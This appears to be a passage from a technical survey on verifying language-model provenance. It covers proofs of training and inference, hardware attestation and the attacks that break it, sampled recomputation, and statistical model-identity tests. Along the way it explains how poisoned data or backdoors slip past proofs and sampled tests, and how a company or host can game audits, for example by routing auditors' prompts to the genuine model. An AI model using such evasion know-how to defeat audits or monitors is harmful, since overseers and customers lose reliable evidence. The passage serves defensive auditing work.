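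*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves training one iteration at a time and doesn't require the trainer to decide in advance how many iterations to run. The trainer's work still grows with every step. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, the software company's 190 steps would take about 48 hours and a million steps would take more than 28 years. W0 is also much larger than VGG-11.

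### Proving updates or only weight differences

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids most of this computation by leaving the training steps out of the proof. Its times look far better than the others, but its proof establishes much less.

| System | What it proves | Tested on | Time to prove | Proof size and time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Forward pass, backward pass and weight update | Networks with tens of millions of parameters | Reduced by handling layers and steps together | Combined proof for many layers and steps |
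| Kaizen | Every iteration of gradient descent on committed data | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per iteration | Designed to be short and quick to check |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every adapter update, with the declared data and settings | Adapters of rank 8 and 16, with 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | About 4–6 MB; under 0.2 seconds |
| ZKPROV | A signed dataset description and the difference between two sets of weights | Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 to 32 layers in the proof | 0.84–1.45 seconds per answer | 0.43–1.06 seconds to verify |

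Adapters are a natural place to start because, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out, the large base model stays fixed. If the software company trained W1 as an adapter, the times in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* suggest that proving 190 steps would take 53 to 99 minutes, assuming 2,048 tokens per step. A batch of 64 dialogues with 500 tokens each contains about 32,000 tokens. If the time grows in proportion, the proof would take 14 to 26 hours, which a company could accept for a medical model.

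The company would have to train with proof-friendly approximations, including fixed-point arithmetic, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3% in the tests. The clinic would get evidence that the listed dialogues and settings produced the adapter. An employee who secretly added 100 poisoned examples could not produce a valid proof that the resulting weights came from the clean list. If the examples were already in the committed dialogues, the proof would be valid and the backdoor would remain.

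ZKPROV would not stop that employee. It works as follows:

1. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of its dataset that includes the dataset's root.
2. The company fine-tunes W0 and calculates the difference ΔW = W1 − W0 for each layer.
3. It derives a vector v from the secret random numbers in its commitments to the description and signature, then calculates the inner product B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩.
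4. With each answer, it proves that the signature is valid and that it calculated ΔW and B correctly.

For example, let W0 = (1, 2), W1 = (4, 1) and v = (2, 5). Then ΔW = (3, −1) and B = 6 − 5 = 1. If the company had secretly trained on other data and reached W1 = (0, 3), then ΔW would be (−1, 1) and B would be −2 + 5 = 3. Both versions pass because both calculations are correct, and the proof does not check whether the signed dataset produced the weights.

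Namazi and colleagues claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the authorised data, but their soundness theorem covers a narrower case, in which a company uses a description that the authority never signed. Their proof also includes a hash of each answer, but the hash does not show that the model produced the answer.

The timings also call for caution. Those for 16 and 32 layers match those for two and three datasets with eight layers each to a hundredth of a millisecond, which suggests a copying error. The test with one dataset used about 10,000 constraints for 800,000 parameters, too few to check every weight difference separately.

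### The case for proofs at frontier scale

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a different design could cover the pretraining of the largest models. Its main concern is government oversight. Under the EU AI Act and similar rules, regulators use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny, but they depend on developers to report it truthfully. The same proofs could give the clinic evidence that W0 came from D.

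An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues blame this on two features of existing systems: they prove the whole computation, and they convert it to fixed-point arithmetic first. The proposed design avoids both:

1. Before training, the laboratory publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset's root and the root of the starting weights. The specification itself stays private.
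2. The laboratory sets up its processors so that repeating a step gives identical bits.
3. At every step, it hashes six sets of intermediate values for each layer and adds the results to a chain of records.
4. A device on the network hashes the traffic between machines. Ideally, the auditor owns this device.
5. After the laboratory can no longer change the records, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its calculations. The laboratory repeats the step and proves that these entries match the records and that it calculated them correctly.

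The network device matters because a laboratory could otherwise invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened.

For each multiplication and addition, the proof checks the floating-point operation that the processor performed, using about 90 constraints. Doing this for an entire run would be far too expensive, so the auditor samples 4,605 entries from a calculation. If a share f of the entries is wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

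(1 − f)^4605.

The probability that a change escapes detection is about 10⁻²⁰ for f = 1% but 63% for f = 0.01%, so small changes are often missed. The auditor also checks only some training steps. The chain connects W0 to its starting weights, but a false link at an unchecked step can pass, as it can in replay.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. For a run that costs $100 million, the main items are:

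| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making every step repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Overhead on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight processors |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | Expected after optimization; an existing method adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under $0.1 million | 81 terabytes, at 810 GB per step |

They expect the proofs themselves to add a fraction of a percent of the training budget, and a combined proof to be about 200 KB. They think a deployable prototype is about three years away, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips.

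The 2% to 10% figure applies to one way of dividing a model among processors. Many large runs also split individual layers, and the available settings for making that repeatable cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This excludes some of the largest current models, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the design could be extended to cover these cases without a redesign.

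Nobody has run anything close to the proposal's full design. The nearest example the proposal cites is VeriLoRA, which proved one adapter-training step for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, using fixed-point arithmetic and leaving most of the model unchanged. The proposal targets complete training runs for models with 100 billion to a trillion parameters, and it acknowledges that its target values have not yet been measured.

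The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which, according to the paper, nobody has demonstrated. That claim conflicts with the paper's own descriptions of zkDL and VeriLoRA, unless it refers to a proof in floating-point arithmetic. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need to be redesigned. The paper therefore offers a plausible research plan, but the word "possible" in its title rests on estimates.

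*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network devices and random samples from records fixed in advance, but takes a more cautious approach to checking the samples. Its tentative first plan is to examine them on machines cut off from all networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature".

### Proving a result instead of a training run

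A proof about the finished model avoids the need to prove each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close a model is to an optimum, where its error on the training data is as low as possible. The size of the statement being proved does not depend on the number of training steps. For an LLM, this would be weak evidence about poisoning, because 250 undeclared documents would barely change the average error over a trillion tokens.

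Liang and colleagues prove a model's score on texts that an auditor chooses. The auditor picks a measure, the trainer commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the texts only after that commitment. Possible measures include prediction error, the difference in error between two groups of people, and performance on requests that the model should refuse. An unusually low error on one document can suggest that the model has memorised it.

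Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens. These times come from tests of the model's main operations, not a complete proof. The method uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may score slightly differently from the original.

The clinic could use zkLLMPoT to learn that W1 passes a medical examination without seeing the weights. zkLLMPoT does not show how a model was trained, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", so the clinic would not learn whether W1 came from W0 or whether anyone trained it on the clinical dialogues.

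### A valid proof and a wrong conclusion

A correct proof that a model scored highly on one dataset can still mislead auditors about its accuracy on new data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) obtained a valid proof that a model was over 99% accurate on an auditor's dataset, but its accuracy was below 30% on new cases from the same population.

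They explain the attack with an insurance company that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The company knows the audit cases in advance and uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. It builds its training data as follows:

1. It includes every audit case with the correct decision.
2. For each case, it adds near copies in which one number is slightly higher or lower, all labelled "deny".
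3. It trains the tree honestly on this data until every final group contains only one kind of decision.

A case with 10 numerical features gets 20 near copies. Luck and colleagues prove that the finished tree approves a claim only if the claim is almost identical to an approved audit case. The tree classifies every audit case correctly but denies nearly everyone else.

The experiments also reversed the correct labels in the rest of the training data, so the models did worse than a coin toss on new cases. The tests used six public datasets, with audits of 500 or 1,000 cases. A similar attack on three of the datasets produced models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit and very unequally afterward.

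The proof remains valid because it covers only a true statement about one committed model and one fixed set of cases. The auditor wants to draw a conclusion about future cases, which requires a test set that did not influence the model. An additional proof of training would not help, since the company did train the tree on its committed data. Comparing the training data with the audit data may not help either, because the attacker can add extra copies of the audit cases to make the averages similar enough to pass a standard statistical test.

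Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these are vulnerable only if the audit uses public data, which their descriptions allow. The three resistant schemes guarantee results only for the cases they check. The main attacks and the formal proof concern decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. But LLM developers have the same incentive to cheat whenever an audit reuses a public benchmark.

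### Committing the model before choosing the test

The remedy is for the company to commit to the finished model first. The auditor then draws new cases independently of the model and its training data, and the company proves its score on them. The company cannot fit the model to these cases because it sees them only after committing.

The auditor also has to allow for luck. Suppose the highest acceptable error is t and the auditor passes any model whose measured error is at most t + δ. For a sample of n cases, the chance of passing a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is at most

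2 · e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 2%, this is about 0.07%. If t is 5%, a model that passes almost certainly has a true error of no more than 9%. Halving δ to 1% with the same confidence takes 40,000 cases. Large samples take a long time to prove for a language model. If each text took the 131 seconds that Liang and colleagues measured for a model with 13 billion parameters, 10,000 texts would take one prover about 15 days.

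Having the company commit to its model before the auditor chooses test cases does not help if the cases come from a public benchmark, because the company could have trained on them before it committed. The auditor also needs new cases for each audit, since the company sees the ones used. Luck and colleagues suggest that further cryptography could hide the cases, or that auditors could keep checking the model on real users' data.

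Some properties, such as differential privacy, are proved without a test set. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a model, usually by adding random noise during training. A company can weaken this protection by entering the same record many times, because the standard calculation of the noise assumes each person appears once. The proof that the company added the noise correctly would still be valid. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, which would expose copies, but leave an efficient and secure version to future work.

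An independent test can also miss a backdoor in W1. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if it did, a single harmful answer would change the measured error by 0.01 percentage points, and the model would probably still pass.

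## Proving which weights a server is running

The clinic can verify every signature on W2, test the file thoroughly, and still get its letters from a different model, because the clinic sees only the text that server S returns. A host that wants to save money could load a smaller model, which needs fewer processors. An administrator could attach another adapter or rewrite the system prompt. If the clinic asks the server for the digest of its weights, a dishonest host can report the digest of an untouched copy of W2 kept on disk while answering from other weights.

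The clinic therefore needs evidence that the host cannot fake. It could come from a chip in the server, from a verifier who recomputes some of the answers, or from a proof that accompanies each answer.

### A signed report from the chip

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor shields from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. Recent server processors can shield a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with other customers. The result is called a confidential VM. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP, while Intel's older SGX shields single programs. The clinic would check a confidential VM as follows:

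1. At manufacture, the chip maker gives each processor a secret. A signing key comes from this secret, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the VM starts, the processor hashes its initial code and settings. The resulting digest is the measurement.
3. The clinic sends a fresh random number, so that the host cannot replay an old report.
4. The processor signs a report with the measurement, the random number and the version of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.
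5. The GPU, which does most of the model's arithmetic, signs a report of its own about its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on.
6. The clinic traces both signatures to the makers' certificates, checks the random number and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

If everything matches, the clinic has evidence that approved software started in a genuine protected environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends partly on how current the list of expected values is.

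Expected values are also hard to interpret if outsiders cannot inspect the software behind them. Google signs the measurements of the firmware for its confidential VMs but does not publish the source code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on trusted processors. Microsoft has published the source code of a similar layer, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version was built from it. In both cases the clinic can establish that it got the software the provider intended without knowing everything it does.

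*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the confidential VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so any weakness in the processor's protection also weakens the GPU's. Some services check the GPU's report inside the VM and never pass it to the user, who then relies on the VM's software for that check.

### Getting the weight digest into the report

The measurement covers the code the VM starts with. The server normally loads the weights afterwards, as data, so two servers running the same software with different models can produce identical measurements. The clinic could therefore verify such a report and still learn nothing about W2.

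*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment that builds the expected digests into the measured software. The server downloads the weights, tokenizer and configuration separately, and a start-up program checks them against the built-in digests before vLLM, a widely used serving program, can load the model. Changing a built-in digest would also change the measurement.

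In the design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the measured server hashes whatever weights it loads and adds the digest to the signed evidence. The clinic can trust the digest because it can read the open-source program that computed it. This design suits companies that keep their weights secret, and the same software can serve any model without a new measurement.

Processors reserve a small field in the report for values that the software supplies. Let n be the clinic's random number, k the server's public key for the encrypted connection and d the digest of the weights. The software could fill the field with

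H(n, k, d).

The clinic knows n and k and expects a certain d, so it can compute the same hash and compare.

A loader can still check one file and then use another, as Diffusers did. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) avoids this by reading each file into memory once, checking its name and digest, and building the model from those same bytes. The paper compares this with a loader that makes the same checks but then lets the serving software reopen the files.

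A correct digest at start-up does not prove how the server produced each later answer. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that attestation certifies the installed software but does not guarantee what the device computes later. The clinic has to read the software's code to work out how it will behave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) narrows this gap with a system that signs a statement for each result, linking the model's digest, the inputs, the system prompt and the output. An administrator could not change the prompt without changing the statement. However, the system hashes the base model and adapter only once, at start-up, and reuses that digest for every answer.

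### Serving, evaluation and training in protected hardware

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has processed some requests from Apple devices since 2024, combines attestation with a transparency log. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in the log, and a user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears there. Apple therefore cannot secretly send one user's requests to a special version that researchers had no chance to inspect. A user can verify which model answered from such a log only if its entries also identify the exact weights.

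Attestation can also connect a served model to its test results. In *Attestable Audit*, an auditing program runs a benchmark on the secret weights inside a confidential VM with a protected GPU, then issues a certificate that ties the score to the weights' digest. When a server later reports the same digest, the clinic knows that the score belongs to that model. Like a zero-knowledge proof of a score, the audit keeps the weights secret. The audit takes far less computation because it runs the model in the ordinary way, but the clinic has to trust the chip makers. The attack that Luck and colleagues demonstrated would work here too if the software company had seen the questions before it fixed the weights.

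For training, the program that loads the dialogues and updates the weights would run inside the confidential VM and sign the digests of its inputs and output. An employee could no longer add 100 poisoned dialogues without recording them, provided the measured program accepts only the listed files and has no other way to fetch data. Atlas and *PAL*M* (2026) apply attestation to stages of a model's life beyond serving. *PAL*M* assumes that the host may be hostile but that Intel's processor and protection software and NVIDIA's H100 GPU are trustworthy. It excludes physical attacks.

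Protected hardware need not slow a model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without protection on a server with Intel TDX and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs:

| Work | Loss of speed with protection |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with improved software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
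| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving on one GPU, with standard software in an unfavourable mode | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The delay comes from encrypting traffic between the chips; the arithmetic takes no longer. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a serving program may send almost 200 commands per step of text generation. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded all the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the factor fell to 1.04. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links.

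Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures. However, their paired method is sound, and they also report the configurations that performed badly. They did not measure start-up or attestation. Loading the weights should add little time, because the encrypted link to a GPU carries about 10 GB per second, so 35 GB would take about 3.5 seconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attesting a single application took about 1% longer than attesting the processor and GPU alone.

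### Attacks on trusted processors

All these systems rely on the assumption that only a genuine, properly protected chip can sign a report. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken this assumption, often with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory.

Many of the attacks exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. To protect large amounts of memory quickly, the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. Someone monitoring the memory connection can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports, from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully trusted and up to date. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000.

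| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical access; under $1,000 | Forged reports for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical access; under €50 | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access; under $1,000 | Forged reports for Intel SGX and TDX; secrets from AMD confidential VMs |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Forged reports for AMD's EPYC Milan processors |
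| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the software and brief physical access; under $200 | Forged reports for Intel TDX; a more limited effect on AMD |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Altered memory and faked reports on AMD SEV-SNP |

KU Leuven, whose researchers took part in the work, gave the price for Battering RAM. With a forged report, a host could claim any measurement and any weight digest. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, and ran a language-model application that passed both checks with no protection. The GPU's separate key did not prevent this because nothing reliably tied the GPU's report to the machine presenting it.

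De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploit a different weakness in *DDRop*. The processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot tell whether the data is current. Their interposer silently discards some writes, so the processor keeps using old data. They used this on Intel TDX to switch a confidential VM into debug mode and forge its reports.

The two attacks that need no interposer matter more to a customer of a large data centre, where an outsider has little chance of opening a server. BadFuse, which Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe, starts with an old firmware flaw. AMD had expected that customers could protect themselves by rejecting reports from old firmware. To stop old firmware from posing as new, the chip derives the signing key for version v from a root seed s, roughly as follows:

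kᵥ = s hashed 255 − v times.

Firmware that holds one value can hash it again to get the values for older versions, but cannot reverse the hash to get a newer one. Shen and Qin recovered s, the starting value of this chain, which gives the keys for every version. Once s is known, a report that lists the latest firmware no longer shows that the chip is running it. Shen and Qin tested Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, and do not claim the same result for later chips.

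Mior also gives the operator's software more power than it should have. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that the attack requires control of the BIOS, which starts the machine, and the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines. A dishonest cloud provider controls both. So far the researchers have shown the attack only in laboratory tests.

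### The makers' replies and the root of trust

Intel and AMD regard the interposer attacks as outside what their products protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for newer memory, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports the same response to DDRop. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD replied to BadFuse that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a flaw already made public. That reply is weak because the defence against the earlier flaw was to reject old firmware, and BadFuse defeats that defence.

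The makers' documents excluded physical attacks, but the clinic wanted attestation to check its host, which has physical access to the server. After TEE.fail, a valid Intel signature shows that the signing key came from a genuine chip, but an attacker may have that chip. If the clinic accepts every chip that Intel has certified, an attacker can use one stolen key to impersonate a server anywhere.

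The clinic can shrink this risk by accepting only particular machines. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that a machine's owner sign its processor's unique identifier. The clinic checks the chip maker's signature as before, then checks that the identifier in the report also appears in a certificate from the expected cloud provider. A key stolen from another machine fails this second check because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The check added about 5 milliseconds. The owner can also withdraw a compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker.

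Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD offers cloud providers a key that ties a report to them. The Ritual employee complained in the post that Google's confidential VMs carried no Google signature, so someone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looked the same. Microsoft's and Amazon's reports do identify the provider.

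All of these schemes add the machine's owner to the clinic's root of trust. They stop a stranger with a stolen key, but not a provider that attacks its own servers or an employee who reaches one unobserved. The Ritual post says the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, but argues that guards, cameras and the number of people who would have to keep quiet make it unattractive in a large data centre. The schemes probably protect the clinic well enough against a careless administrator or a cheating reseller, but they provide poor evidence if the provider itself is determined to cheat.

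Network attackers can exploit the same confusion about which machine is at the other end. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research into attested TLS, which ties a report to an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of doing this, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among others. Including the server's key in H(n, k, d) is a similar method, so the clinic should not rely on it alone. Sakurai argues that the owner's certificate would help here too.

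### Weights that change after the check

A digest describes the weights when they were hashed, and changing even one bit in memory afterward can matter. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, five of which set its size as a power of two. Flipping the highest of these five turns 0.5 into 32,768. In W2, each weight has only four bits, and groups of weights share a scaling factor that is often a 16-bit number. Flipping the same bit in that factor would distort every weight in the group.

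Such faults can be deliberate. In 2025, GPUHammer showed that a program sharing an NVIDIA A6000 GPU could flip bits in another program's memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory. One flip was enough to ruin an image-recognition model's accuracy. NVIDIA advised turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. A random flip that wrecks the model is easy to notice. To make W2 recommend a particular drug, an attacker would need precise control over which bits changed.

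Attacks on trusted processors give a host more control than that. Mior lets the host modify a confidential VM's memory. DDRop could in principle leave stale data where new weights should be, though its researchers used it for other purposes. Its interposer cannot reach weights that are already in the GPU's own memory.

The server could rehash its weights at intervals to catch lasting changes. An attacker could avoid detection by restoring the original bits before each hash, though random timing makes this harder. The measured software must also either block legitimate-looking changes, such as an adapter that an administrator loads after start-up, or hash the new adapter and issue a new report. These measures don't help if the host can forge the report.

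### Re-running a sample of the answers

A verifier who has a copy of W2 can check the answers without relying on the server's hardware. The host logs each prompt and answer with the generation settings. The verifier picks entries at random, runs each prompt and answer through its own copy, and checks whether W2 would have produced that answer. Checking an answer takes less time than generating it because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

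Rounding makes the comparison inexact, as it does when training is replayed. A busy server groups requests from many users, and each change in the grouping can change the order in which it adds numbers, and so how the sums round. If the model gives "daily" a score of 7.312 and "twice" 7.309, a rounding difference of 0.005 could reverse their ranking, and every later word might then differ too. The verifier therefore tests one token at a time, using the server's own preceding text as input.

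Outputs also vary because most services choose randomly among likely tokens. If the host has to use a random seed that the verifier knows, the verifier can repeat the choice and see which token should have been picked. An honest server will occasionally pick the runner-up when the top two are nearly tied, but a token that should have lost by a wide margin points to a different model, prompt or settings.

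A single mismatched token is weak evidence of cheating, so the verifier counts mismatches over many tokens. Suppose an honest server's tokens differ from the verifier's 1% of the time and a cheaper model's differ 4% of the time. In 300 tokens, the verifier expects 3 mismatches from the honest server and 12 from one running the cheaper model. If it raises an alarm at 8 or more, it will wrongly flag the honest server about 1% of the time and miss the cheaper model just under 10% of the time. With 1,000 tokens and an alarm at 23, both error rates fall below 0.2%. These rates assume mismatches are independent, and a real verifier would have to measure the honest server's mismatch rate on the hardware in question.

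DiFR, a method from 2025, checks the model using its output tokens and a shared seed. In its developers' tests, it almost perfectly distinguished a model from its four-bit version within 300 tokens. TOPLOC, also from 2025, has the server save a compact code of the model's largest internal values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its developers' tests, it caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Internal values contain far more information than the chosen tokens, so fewer tokens are enough, but the host has to change its serving software to record the values. Both sets of results come from changes the developers chose, and a host that knows the detection threshold could look for a cheaper model that stays just below it.

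Recomputation also requires trust in the verifier. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which uses the method to detect weights being smuggled out in a model's answers, relies on a verification server that runs its code correctly. It suggests keeping the code simple and rarely changing it, running it on protected GPUs or even slow ordinary processors, and having independent teams run several servers. The clinic's sampled prompts also contain patients' details, so it could re-run them on its own computer, where speed hardly matters.

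As in the replay of training, the host must commit to its log before it learns which answers the verifier will pick. Random checks will still probably miss a host that alters a single letter. A customer without the weights cannot use this method and can only test the service's answers from outside.

### Proving each answer

A proof of inference verifies each answer it accompanies, without trusted hardware or a verifier who has the weights. Luck and colleagues describe how this would work after an audit. The company publishes a commitment to the audited model, then sends the customer a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. The proof shows that the answer came from the customer's input and the committed model, so the check fails if the company switches to another model.

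The obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof. The partial test by Liang and colleagues took 131 seconds for 512 tokens and 13 billion parameters. This is a rough guide to the time needed to prove an answer, since scoring a text and checking an answer both require running the model once over the tokens. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes for a model of that size in 2024. If the clinic sends 200 letters a day, the proofs would take a little over seven hours of computing at the newer speed, which is conceivable for a single customer. A public service with millions of requests could not afford that much computing for each one.

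For W2, a proof doesn't need to hide the weights, because anyone can download them. Luck and colleagues note that dropping secrecy makes such proof systems more efficient. The host could also prove only a random sample of its answers, chosen after it has sent them, though a sample can miss rare changes.

A proof of inference does not hide prompts from the host, which has to read them to compute the answers. Of the methods in this table, only protected hardware is designed to keep prompts secret from the host.

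| Method | Whom the clinic must trust | Overhead | What a cheating host could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the file | The signer | Time to hash the file | Serve any other model |
| Attested software without a weight digest | Chip makers; authors of the software; whoever guards the machine | About 1–3% when well configured, up to about 40% otherwise | Load other weights |
| Attested software with a weight digest | The same parties | The same, plus hashing at start-up | Forge a report with a stolen key; alter weights after the check |
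| The same, with the owner's certificate | The same parties and the machine's owner | About 5 milliseconds more per check | Attack its own certified machines |
| Re-running sampled answers | The verifier and its server | One pass over each sampled text | Change a few answers; stay within the tolerance; read the prompts |
| Proof for every answer | The proof system; whoever vouches for the commitment | About 131 seconds for 512 tokens with 13 billion parameters | Read the prompts; refuse to answer |

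## Testing a model's identity and ancestry without records

For most published models, nobody has prepared signed records, attestation reports or proofs. The clinic can still use statistical tests to check whether S answers as W2 would and whether W1 is related to W0, without help from the host or the producers. The tests use the clinic's own copy of W2, the answers from S, and the published weights W0 and W1.

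Each test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "S gives the same answers as W2". The test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, so a very small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that is false. If a test has low power, a large p-value is only weak evidence for the null hypothesis.

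### Comparing a service's answers with a reference model

Most services choose their words partly at random, so a single answer that differs from W2's proves nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers instead. The clinic would apply their test as follows:

1. It picks about 25 prompts and collects some ten answers to each from S and from its own copy of W2, with the same settings.
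2. It measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. It computes D = (average similarity among W2's answers) + (average similarity among S's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).
4. It draws both groups from W2 a thousand times to see how large D gets by chance.

For example, suppose W2 answers "take one daily" and "take one nightly", while S answers "use two daily" and "use two nightly". The two answers from each source match in two word positions. An answer from W2 and an answer from S match in 0.5 positions on average, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If S were running W2, D would be close to zero on average.

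Gao and colleagues tested five open models that they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power to detect these changes was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

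The test caught every swap of one model for another outside the Llama family, but it distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. A host could save money by serving the smaller version in place of the larger one.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, when fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance. Each audit cost under a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test does not show why a service differs. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers, which a sampling setting could explain as easily as different weights.

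Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Providers can change their software at any time, so the counts describe the services as they were in 2024, not necessarily as they are today.

The rank-based uniformity test of 2025, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each prompt, the customer generates about 100 answers with the reference model, scores these and the service's answer by how highly the reference model ranks their tokens, and finds where the service's answer falls among the others. If the service runs the same model, every position is equally likely. The clinic could run this test on its ordinary requests, which would make the audit hard for a host to recognise.

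*AgentProv* (2026) audits services that act as agents by recording which tool the model chooses in a set of fixed situations. Suppose that, in one situation, the reference model searches the web 70% of the time, opens a calendar 20% of the time and uses no tool 10% of the time. If the service's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%, the squared distance between the two distributions is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With enough samples, the test can detect any difference in these choices, but it would miss a change that affects only the wording of answers.

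All three tests sample ordinary behaviour, so they would probably miss an adapter that affects only one prompt in 1,000. A host that recognises an auditor's prompts could also send them to the correct model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. When the host shares its random seed, the clinic can instead use token-by-token recomputation, which is more sensitive.

### Testing whether two models were trained separately

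Similar outputs are poor evidence that one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that CodeLlama's outputs differ more from Llama 2's than Amber's do, although CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and other developers trained Amber from scratch. The paper looks for evidence of ancestry in the weights instead.

Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, small calculations that run side by side. Their order does not matter, because swapping two units along with the weights leading into and out of them does not change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect similar units to be in the same positions in two models trained separately. Fine-tuning changes each unit but does not move it.

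The test matches every unit in a layer of one model to the most similar unit in the same layer of the other. It then measures how well the positions agree with the rank correlation

r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

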